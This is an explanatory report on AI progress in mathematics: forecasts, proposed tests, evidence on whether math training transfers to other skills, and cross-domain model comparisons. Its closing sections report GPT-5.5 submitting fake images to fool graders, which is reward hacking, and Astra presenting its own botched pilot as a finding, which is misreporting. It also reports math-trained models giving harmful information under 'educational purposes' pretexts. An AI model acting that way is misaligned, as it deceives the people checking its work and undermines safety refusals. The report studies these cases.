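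Even if hard problems do force models to invent concepts, people may not be able to use those concepts. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) argues that training rewards proofs that pass the proof checker, whether or not people can read them. The Riemann proof fits this worry well. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Understanding AI in August that the evidence was consistent both with AI hitting a ceiling at new theories and with further training getting past it. Theory-building lacks a reward that takes little compute to calculate, which is a good reason to expect it to lag behind proof. But Runge's measure shows that such work may be possible to reward in principle, with enough compute.

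### Forecasts that are still open

Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, made the boldest forecast. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. According to *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026), he predicted in his medal lecture that this would happen in the next few years and would include making conjectures and insightful definitions.

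Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expects people to keep providing the theories and AI to fill in the technical details. As AI improves, he says, mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail. His forecast is therefore almost impossible to refute, because mathematicians could call any task AI takes over "technical".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in June that AI would surpass people at mathematics within ten years. His reason, according to Leodex's *Geoffrey Hinton predicts AI will surpass humans in math within 10 years*, is that mathematics is a closed system, like chess or Go. Tsimerman also describes it this way. Klainerman disagrees. He thinks mathematics looks closed only if you reduce it to famous problems in established fields, and that physics keeps supplying questions mathematicians would not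 have thought of. He also calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralize young mathematicians. That may be a reason to present the predictions tactfully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

In his August essay, Litt described a scenario to avoid, in which models build theories and make conjectures from 2029, and said it was "not a prediction". In September he assumed that AI would soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, but didn't name a year.

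*How powerful the foundational models will be at the end of 2026*, a February forecast by An, has the nearest deadline. It covers only proofs in ordinary prose and compares AI with the median professional mathematician. AI has very probably met that standard for writing proofs, since few professionals could match the October results. There is less public evidence about how well it checks them.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Task | Expected by | Before the Riemann proof? |
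|---|---|---|---|---|
| An | February | Writing and checking research proofs better than the median professional | End of 2026 | Yes |
| Hinton | June | Mathematics in general | 2036 | Yes |
| Tsimerman | July | Professional mathematicians' work, including conjectures and definitions | "Next few years" | Yes |
| Deng | July | People keep building theories | No date | Yes |
| Litt | September | Most or all aspects of mathematics | "Soon" (a premise) | Yes |
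| Runge | October | Proving and validating results better than the best people | Already | Yes |
| Klainerman | October | All theorem proving | "Still far" | Yes |

Hinton and Tsimerman could both be right, since "the next few years" falls within ten years. Runge and Klainerman disagree more sharply. Runge's claim is too strong if it covers every theorem, because systems still fail on problems that people have solved. But the Riemann proof came only weeks later and made Klainerman's "still far" harder to defend, even though an expert guided the AI.

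Tao said in July that mathematics was very close to having a major result that AI had proved and verified but that nobody could understand or explain. His forecast came true when Alpöge released the Riemann proof, which nobody could understand or explain at the time.

*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), an essay written after the proof, doesn't predict when AI will surpass people in the rest of mathematics. Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to asking what will happen to mathematics because that treats mathematicians as spectators, and he would rather ask what they want to happen. Choosing questions is partly a decision about what to value, and mathematicians still have to make that decision even if a model can predict their choices perfectly.

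### If the aim is human understanding

Many mathematicians say they prove theorems to understand something. Michael Harris writes in Boston Review that nine in ten of his department's grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation this year use the word "understand" in their abstracts. William Thurston learned early in his career that proving theorems is different from helping others understand them. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but he explained the ideas badly. Other mathematicians left the field, and research in it largely stopped.

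In an essay from February 2026, Litt imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who could find and explain any proof. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that mathematicians there would "immediately get to work" and ask questions until they understood. AI could then be superhuman at producing mathematics without making mathematicians pointless, because nobody can understand a proof for someone else.

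Borretti replies in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* that people won't be the audience for new mathematics. In this view, AI systems will use it for science and engineering, and companies that wait for humans to understand it will lose to those that don't. Borretti's argument is about who will pay for mathematics, while Litt's is about why people would want to do it. Both could be right, in which case people might continue to do mathematics with much less funding.

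AI can be compared with people on understanding too, since it might become better than people at helping others understand. Williamson says that mathematicians settled on proof as a stand-in for understanding because understanding is hard to assess. Still, university examiners already assess it, for example by asking a student for the main idea of a proof, or by changing an assumption and asking which step fails. Gamburd recounts that Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's work on fluids to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Examiners accept such explanations as evidence that a person understands, so the same tests could be used for AI, though someone who thinks of understanding as an inner experience may object that they miss it.

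### Tests that could settle the question

Peter Sarnak, Tsimerman's doctoral adviser, has proposed a test of whether AI can do without human theories. In his "AlphaZero Test", which Gamburd describes, a system with no outside data or theory has to decide whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that when the infinite product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… is multiplied out, the coefficient of qᵖ for any prime p has absolute value at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 91. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using theories that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built. Sarnak expects a system without such theories to fail.

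Today's leading models can't take this test, because they learned from human mathematics. Tao makes a related point in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), crediting AI's success to mature theories and textbooks. Failing the test wouldn't show that AI is worse than people, because no mathematician starts from nothing either. AI might also pass without being able to build theories, by finding a long proof that needs none.

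Gowers's test is closer to what mathematicians value. He asks for proofs whose methods are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. Judging this requires a proof people can read and a panel to decide whether its methods seem natural.

The "AI alone" test measures whether people still add anything, and Yang, Mulat and Chen use the same criterion to separate two types of mathematical superintelligence. The test would need many problems, because a small gap could easily be due to chance.

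The open questions on forecasting sites described earlier mostly concern prizes and benchmark scores. Four questions would cover more of the remaining work:

1. By the end of 2027, will 20 number theorists, judging without knowing the source, rate 50 research questions from an AI higher on average than 50 from authors of recent *Annals* papers?
2. Will an AI working without human guidance publish a definition by the end of 2028 that appears in the main theorems of at least 20 refereed papers by mathematicians outside the company that built it by the end of 2030?
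3. By the end of 2027, in a randomized trial with at least 200 doctoral students, will those who read an AI's explanations of ten recent theorems score at least five percentage points higher on the same oral examination than those who read explanations by experts?
4. By the end of 2028, will an AI alone solve at least as many of 100 unpublished research problems as the same AI with an expert's guidance and the same computing budget?

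## Does training on mathematics make an AI better at other things?

Training a model on mathematics often makes it better at programming and science questions, though usually less than training on those subjects directly does. In a controlled experiment covering law, finance and medicine, it made the model worse. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another, and negative transfer when it makes performance worse.

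The evidence comes mostly from small open-weight models trained by solving problems with known answers, so it is a weak basis for predicting what happens when a company trains a much larger model on research mathematics.

### How to measure transfer

To measure transfer, researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then give the original and the copy the same tests in other subjects. Comparing finished products is less reliable, because a company that trains a model on a lot of mathematics usually adds code and science too. For example, the Russian company Yandex ended the initial training of an 80-billion-parameter model with a stage of hard reasoning problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that this stage raised the model's later score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, from 31.0% to 54.2%. But the stage included programming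 as well as mathematics, so we can't tell from this result how much the mathematics contributed.

Even training on mathematics alone can give misleading results. If the training data contain test questions, the model may simply remember the answers. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed such overlaps before training the models in *Breaking Barriers*.

A model may also give the right answer in a form the scoring program doesn't accept. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that scored 13% on a mathematics test, largely for this reason. After training on worked examples it scored 55%, partly because it had learned the format. The same problem probably affects the results in *When Domains Interact* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026). Before training on mathematics, their model scored about 11% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions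 with four options each, where guessing would score 25%. The training raised this to 20%, still worse than guessing.

Training on mathematics can also make answers longer, and a model may do better at science just because it works for longer before answering. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked length and accuracy together in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Early in training, answers grew much longer while scores on several tests fell. Later, answers became shorter and scores rose, so extra length can't explain all of the improvement.

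### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Much of the later work responds to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025). They surveyed more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most that did well at mathematics had not improved in other domains. The models differed in many ways, so they also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

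The researchers trained copies of the model on about 47,000 mathematics problems using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
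|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming, science, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and spotting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives the average as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0. Even 51.0 overstates the transfer, because more than half of the gain comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The low starting score probably resulted from how Huan and colleagues ran the test, since *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3 for the same untrained model. Without ACPBench, the average gain from reinforcement learning falls from 20.8 points to 9.5.

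Imitation hurt performance partly by spreading habits to tasks where they didn't fit. Huan and colleagues asked both trained models to write a resignation email, then compared each word with what the original model would have preferred. They found 158 shifts after imitation but only 14 after reinforcement learning. The shifts after imitation included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit working through a hard calculation better than writing an email.

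Later experiments suggest that imitation did badly partly because it had less training. Reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, while a model trained by imitation often gets only one solution to each. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, and imitation then transferred about as well as reinforcement learning. Most of these attempts had wrong final answers, but including the wrong ones helped, perhaps because many of their steps were correct.

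Ren and colleagues found that the length of training also affected the results. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics examples, the same Qwen model gained little outside mathematics and became worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA. It also followed instructions slightly better than before.

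Some of the headline gains still overstate how much training on mathematics improved other abilities. Hou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a smaller Qwen model's average on twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Three tests account for about four fifths of that gain. On one of them, a broad knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model that many facts, so it probably learned to give answers it already knew in a form the scoring accepted.

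### Which skills improved and which got worse

Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment with about 48,000 problems and two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The results often went in opposite directions.

| Skill and test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
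| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 25.6 |

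Gemma may have had little to transfer, because it gained only 2.5 points in mathematics while Qwen gained 18.8. Unlike Qwen, Gemma had also learned to follow instructions before the experiment. The large CoQA gains are hard to interpret because the score depends on how closely a model's wording matches a short reference answer.

Programming is the skill most likely to benefit. Hu and colleagues also found that training on mathematics improved coding more reliably than training on code improved mathematics. However, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but made programming 3.23% worse.

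Training on mathematics may improve another skill and still be an inefficient way to teach it. Judging its efficiency requires a comparison with training on the skill itself. The programming row below comes from Ren and colleagues, who trained a 14-billion-parameter model by imitation. The other rows come from Yang and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with 5,000 problems per subject.

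| Skill | Points gained from mathematics | Points gained from direct training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 17.6 | 29.4 | 60% |
| Science | 9.0 | 27.3 | 33% |
| Puzzles | 3.8 | 26.7 | 14% |
| Logic | 9.0 | 76.6 | 12% |

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. Training on logic problems about who is lying improved the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore didn't depend on the subject of the training problems. The model had probably learned a good deal of mathematics during its initial training on text, and practice of almost any kind helped it use that knowledge.

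The order of training matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score was 12.9 points lower than after science alone. When they taught mathematics first, the science score was 2.5 points higher.

The main evidence on law, finance and medicine comes from Hu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It improved at mathematics and programming, but became worse at a group of tests that covered these three fields and checking facts against tables. A larger model might do better, because Ren and colleagues found that a model of similar size gained almost nothing from examples that improved a 14-billion-parameter model in many subjects. However, when Hu and colleagues compared existing models of different sizes, the larger ones didn't transfer more of their gains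 to other fields.

Results are mixed for agents, which take a series of actions in software or a simulated world. *M2A* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that mixing mathematical and agent training doesn't reliably combine the two abilities. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports better results on simulated household tasks and online shopping, but the training combined mathematics with games and rewarded good intermediate moves, so the effect of mathematics isn't isolated.

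*ROSS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with a more recent model. Researchers retrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on its own saved attempts at mathematics problems, and every other score they measured rose, including those for programming, following instructions and calling outside programs. The model was already well trained, so its gains are less likely than an untrained model's to come from learning the answer format.

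The evidence on writing is indirect. *R2-Write* (2026) compares models that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. Reasoning improved creative writing, but much less than it improved mathematics. These models were trained on many subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on mathematics.

### Shared habits and strategies

One explanation for transfer is that mathematics teaches general habits, such as checking a result or going back when an approach fails. Ren and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. It requires trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. After imitating 20,000 long solutions to Countdown puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench.

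However, the solutions came from a larger model, and the student may have picked up that model's wider abilities. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) shows that this can happen, since its student models got better at mathematics from a stronger model's guidance on code or science questions, without seeing any mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on final answers avoids this problem because the model has no teacher to copy.

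Cheng and colleagues explain transfer as a change in how often a model chooses each strategy. Let π₀(z | x) be the probability that the model chooses strategy z on problem x before training, and π(z | x) the probability afterwards. If x is the only training problem, their simplified theory gives the following probability for a new problem x′:

π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × [π(z | x) / π₀(z | x)]^c

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose training raises the probability of strategy A on x from 20% to 80% and lowers that of strategy B from 80% to 20%. On x′, the model originally chose each strategy half the time, and c is 0.5. A's weight is then 0.5 × 4^0.5 = 1, and B's is 0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.25, so the model now chooses A 1/1.25 = 80% of the time. This helps if A also works on x′, but if only B works, the chance of choosing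 a suitable strategy has dropped from 50% to 20%.

The data fit this account fairly well. Qwen answered each of 240 questions 16 times before its training on mathematics and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, all 16 original answers compared pairs of positions directly, but after training, 11 of the 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to search. The original model might still have used binary search occasionally in a larger sample.

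Tasks that look unrelated can also call for similar strategies. *InsightEmb* (2026) describes a program that finds useful advice for an agent doing simulated household tasks. The program worked better after training on 14,846 mathematical examples than after training on 21,318 from the household tasks themselves.

Some habits learned from mathematics do harm elsewhere. After Ren and colleagues trained a model on long mathematical solutions, it gave harmful information more often when asked. It wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes" in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests, up from 6.3% before training. When the training used the same problems and final solutions but left out the long reasoning, the figure was 31.0%. The model may have applied its habit of looking for ways around obstacles to its own refusals.

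How far a habit spreads can depend on small details of the training text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a small model to put its mathematical answers in boxes. It then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. Adding the reason for the boxes to the training examples raised this to 94.5%. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers couldn't explain. Two experiments with the same mathematics problems could therefore produce quite different amounts of transfer.

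### Proofs as programs

Mathematics and programming also share a formal structure. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement corresponds to a type, which describes a kind of data, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program that produces data of that type. Lean makes direct use of this:

```
theorem swapProof (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

def swapPair (A B : Type) : A × B → B × A :=
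  fun p => (p.2, p.1)
```

The theorem is that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. Its proof takes h, a proof of "A and B", and returns its two parts in reverse order. The program below it does the same to a pair of data items.

A commenter on Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* concludes that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, but adds that this may hold only for constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it. An ordinary proof by contradiction may show that a solution exists without giving a way to compute it.

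Even a constructive proof may be too slow to be useful as a program. Suppose a type requires a program to return the items of any list in increasing order. Every program of that type sorts correctly, but one might take a second and another a year to sort the same list. Someone also has to state the requirement, and for most software, deciding exactly what it should do is a large part of the work.

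The correspondence probably explains little of the transfer in the experiments above, because most of them rewarded or selected solutions by their final answers and didn't require formal proofs. The correspondence would matter more for a model that learned to write Lean.

### Graders that work on other tasks

A model that learns to judge mathematical arguments might also learn to judge other work, and its judgments would provide a training reward where no exact checker exists. Another commenter on Hilton's essay expected that if companies reached superhuman ability in mathematics through informal checking, the same approach could extend to tasks that are fairly easy to check, such as much of software engineering.

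There is some direct evidence that training on mathematics helps with programming. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick the best of several solutions. Practice on mathematical solutions also made it better at picking programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. Overall, reinforcement learning improved the model less at picking programs than at picking mathematical solutions. The researchers attribute this partly to the noisier signal from software tests, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests.

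Picking a correct program is still much more like mathematics than judging an essay or a business plan is, because experts may disagree about what makes an essay or a plan good. Hilton accepted that AI performance on easily checked software tasks would stay close to its performance in mathematics, but he expected it to lag behind on less clearly defined work.

### Why transfer may remain narrow

Hilton also expected transfer to weaken as models became superhuman at mathematics, because further progress would depend on specialist intuitions. A number theorist's sense of which estimate will be strong enough for a proof, for example, doesn't help with a contract. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) finds that even within mathematics, practice helps more with problems that need the same kind of reasoning than with problems on the same topic.

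Hilton points out that specialized mathematical ability seems to transfer little in people too. In 1924 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published a study of thousands of American high-school pupils who had taken a reasoning test twice, a year apart. The subjects they studied made little difference. Pupils who started with high scores gained the most, whatever they took, so mathematics could look like good mental training only because able pupils chose it. Comparisons of finished AI models can mislead in the same way.

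People often fail to use a method they know because they don't notice that it applies. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Few people found it, even after reading a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Most found it once the experimenters said the story might help.

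AI models don't necessarily have the same limits as people, since they are trained on far more problems and have already been trained on text about most subjects. *A prediction on AI and mathematics* forecasts that mathematical ability will "generalize far", with superhuman machine-learning research following soon after superhuman mathematics. The gains in programming and science give this view some support. The losses in law, finance and medicine count against it, as does Hu and colleagues' finding that the gap between mathematics and other subjects widened as training went on.

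### Reusing the training methods

Even if a model's mathematical skill didn't transfer, the methods that produced it could still be useful elsewhere. A company can replace the mathematics problems with programming tasks and the answer checker with software tests, then run much the same training. This transfer of method requires new tasks, a new reward and more computing for each subject, while transfer of skill requires none of these.

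Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has already spread beyond mathematics. According to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers established it on mathematics and following instructions, extended it to short programs, and then applied it to long software projects. In the paper's experiment, one pass through 1,700 software tasks improved a model's results on all six outside benchmarks, including one whose tasks take several hours. Researchers introduced the GRPO algorithm for a mathematical model in 2024, and Yang and colleagues used it to teach logic and science.

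Hilton thinks such research benefits, along with the comparative ease of progress, are probably the main reasons companies have prioritized mathematics. He is less optimistic about work where feedback is slow or expensive. For example, someone has to run a small business for months to find out whether a decision was good, and collecting enough examples could take years. He therefore thinks it plausible that AI's progress in such work will lag behind its progress in mathematics by two to five years or more.

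A quick reward isn't always enough either. When Hu and colleagues also used their method on 40,000 questions that required neither mathematics nor programming, the model got better at mathematics but worse on the tests of law, finance and medicine.

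## Are the AIs that lead in mathematics as strong in other work?

The AI models that lead in mathematics are also among the best at most other work, but outside mathematics they often fall well short of skilled people. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the same model tasks from their own office, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. They would have rejected or revised every result if a colleague had submitted it.

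Comparing finished models can show how closely mathematical ability correlates with other abilities in the models people use, but not what caused those abilities.

### Why scores rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means models rank in the same order on both and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

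In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models explains about half of it. Every benchmark listed has a positive weight, and the weights for mathematics and programming are similar, at 0.25 for the main FrontierMath set and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

The correlation between scores on two tests does not depend on how hard each test is. If three models scored 10%, 50% and 90% in mathematics and 1%, 5% and 9% at freelance work, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, but the best model would still fail at 91% of the freelance work.

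The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this easier to see. It combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

The predicted score depends on the model's capability (C_m), the benchmark's difficulty (D_b), and how quickly scores rise with capability (α_b). Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. If two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 190, and α_b is 0.1 for both, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the first and 2% on the second, while a model with 166 should score 93% and 8%. The better model's scores differ by 85 points even though each model has a single capability number.

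Much of the correlation also arises because newer models are better at almost everything. The data on one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Children's height and vocabulary are similarly correlated because both increase with age. To find out whether the leader in mathematics also leads elsewhere, we need to compare models of about the same age.

Those comparisons show smaller but real differences. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a second factor associated with strong performance on long computer tasks and weak performance on vision and mathematics. It was only borderline significant, but the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported much the same pattern in May, though the gap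 in mathematics had almost closed for the newest models. Six months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude's slight weakness on mathematics benchmarks was a poor guide to what it could do with an expert.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a general index of 166, a record 170 for mathematics, and 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to doubling the length of the tasks a model could do. At that rate, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software would be comparable to a 2.3-fold difference in task length. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the general record with 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

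These indices compare models with other models, so they can't show how far each skill is from human level. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the domain indices are built to rise at the same pace as the general one. If AI improved much faster relative to people in mathematics than in software, the two indices would not show it. FrontierMath scores are also so close to the maximum that they would barely differ between a model that solves hard exercises and one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

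*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human scores to the Epoch Capabilities Index and rates each model on four abilities instead of one. Using four abilities predicted missing scores much better than using one. By late August 2026, leading models were above every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning, an ability that includes mathematics. At long tasks such as freelance and software projects, they had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist.

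The human comparisons are weak, because scores exist for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The science tests also reward recall across a whole field. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but that doesn't make the model a better chemist. Human experts still led at abstract puzzles, though this may have changed, since OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of that kind.

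Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because companies work on all of them at once to meet customer demand. Companies' heavy spending on specialized training data is some evidence for the contingent world, and so is Claude's profile, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming. The controlled experiments described earlier suggest a mixture, in which training on mathematics helps with some tasks and hurts others.

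### Time horizons in different kinds of work

A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of the longest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares that person to a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

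In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as having the longest time horizon in METR's data. Its horizon was 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 3.1 hours at 80%. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the best models now complete so many of the tasks that the results depend heavily on the method of analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

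METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared more kinds of work, using data up to March 2025. Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were about 50 times shorter than for other intellectual work. METR estimated that this gap equals about two years of progress. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which implies that the horizon doubles about every four months.

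Horizons grew at very different rates, though, doubling about every three months for contest mathematics and every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. If both rates had continued from March 2025 to December 2026, the mathematics horizon would have grown about 128-fold and the driving horizon about twofold. A model's lead in mathematics over other work can therefore widen even while it improves at both.

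AIs have since become much better at using computers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software. On the original OSWorld, inaccurate mouse clicks caused three quarters of the failures researchers examined. Clicking accurately has little to do with mathematical reasoning, so companies could close this gap by working on it directly.

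### Does ease of checking predict performance?

AI quickly learned to prove theorems partly because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. If that were the main reason, AI should also do well at other tasks that are easy to check and badly at those that need an expert's judgment to check. The table lists tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Work and test | Best result found | Model | Who or what checks it |
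|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 98% | GPT-6 Astra | A program compares answers |
| Video game (Slay the Spire) | Over 90% of runs won | Best models, October | The game's own rules |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | A program inspects the result |
| Controlling a simulated humanoid robot | 61 of 100 episodes | GPT-6.2 Astra | The result in the simulation |
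| Software changes (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Whether a maintainer would accept the change |
| Professional tasks in 11 fields (GDPx) | 19.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Varies by field |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 | People compare it with a professional's work |
| Office and research tasks at Epoch AI | 65% of criteria, no task acceptable | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | People apply the standard for employees |

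The robot result comes from Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The software result, on a test from the coding company Cognition, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the game result in *The Epoch Brief* and add that the best models had struggled to win only six months before.

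If we count only acceptable work at Epoch AI, the order fits well. Every result with an automatic check is above 60%, and every other result is below 50%. But the percentages measure different things, and the people who design a test choose how hard it is. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) value their test for its difficulty. The 19.3% result is also partly due to safety filters, which sometimes stop the leading models from attempting biology and cybersecurity tasks. The tasks that people judge also tend to be longer and less clearly defined, so the way they are checked may not be what makes them hard.

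Comparisons within one kind of work avoid some of these problems. In software, Kan and colleagues describe Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of automatically checked tasks, as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. But when the standard is whether a maintainer would accept the code change, the best model succeeds only about half the time. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

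Two of the team's examples show what goes wrong when a task requires judgment. Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models under test too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, produced a cluttered chart that included too much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these newer models met the standard for employees still. There has been some progress, since the team had already removed one simple charting task from the test after Fable 5.1 began doing it well enough for the results to be used.

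The Remote Labor Index shows why AI might progress more slowly on work that is hard to check. It consists of 240 projects that paying clients gave to freelancers, including animation, architecture and web design. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the median project took a person 11.5 hours. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing human graders with AI graders, but the AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could discover that they were fake only by opening the model itself. A company that trained a model on such grades would partly be training it to fool the grader.

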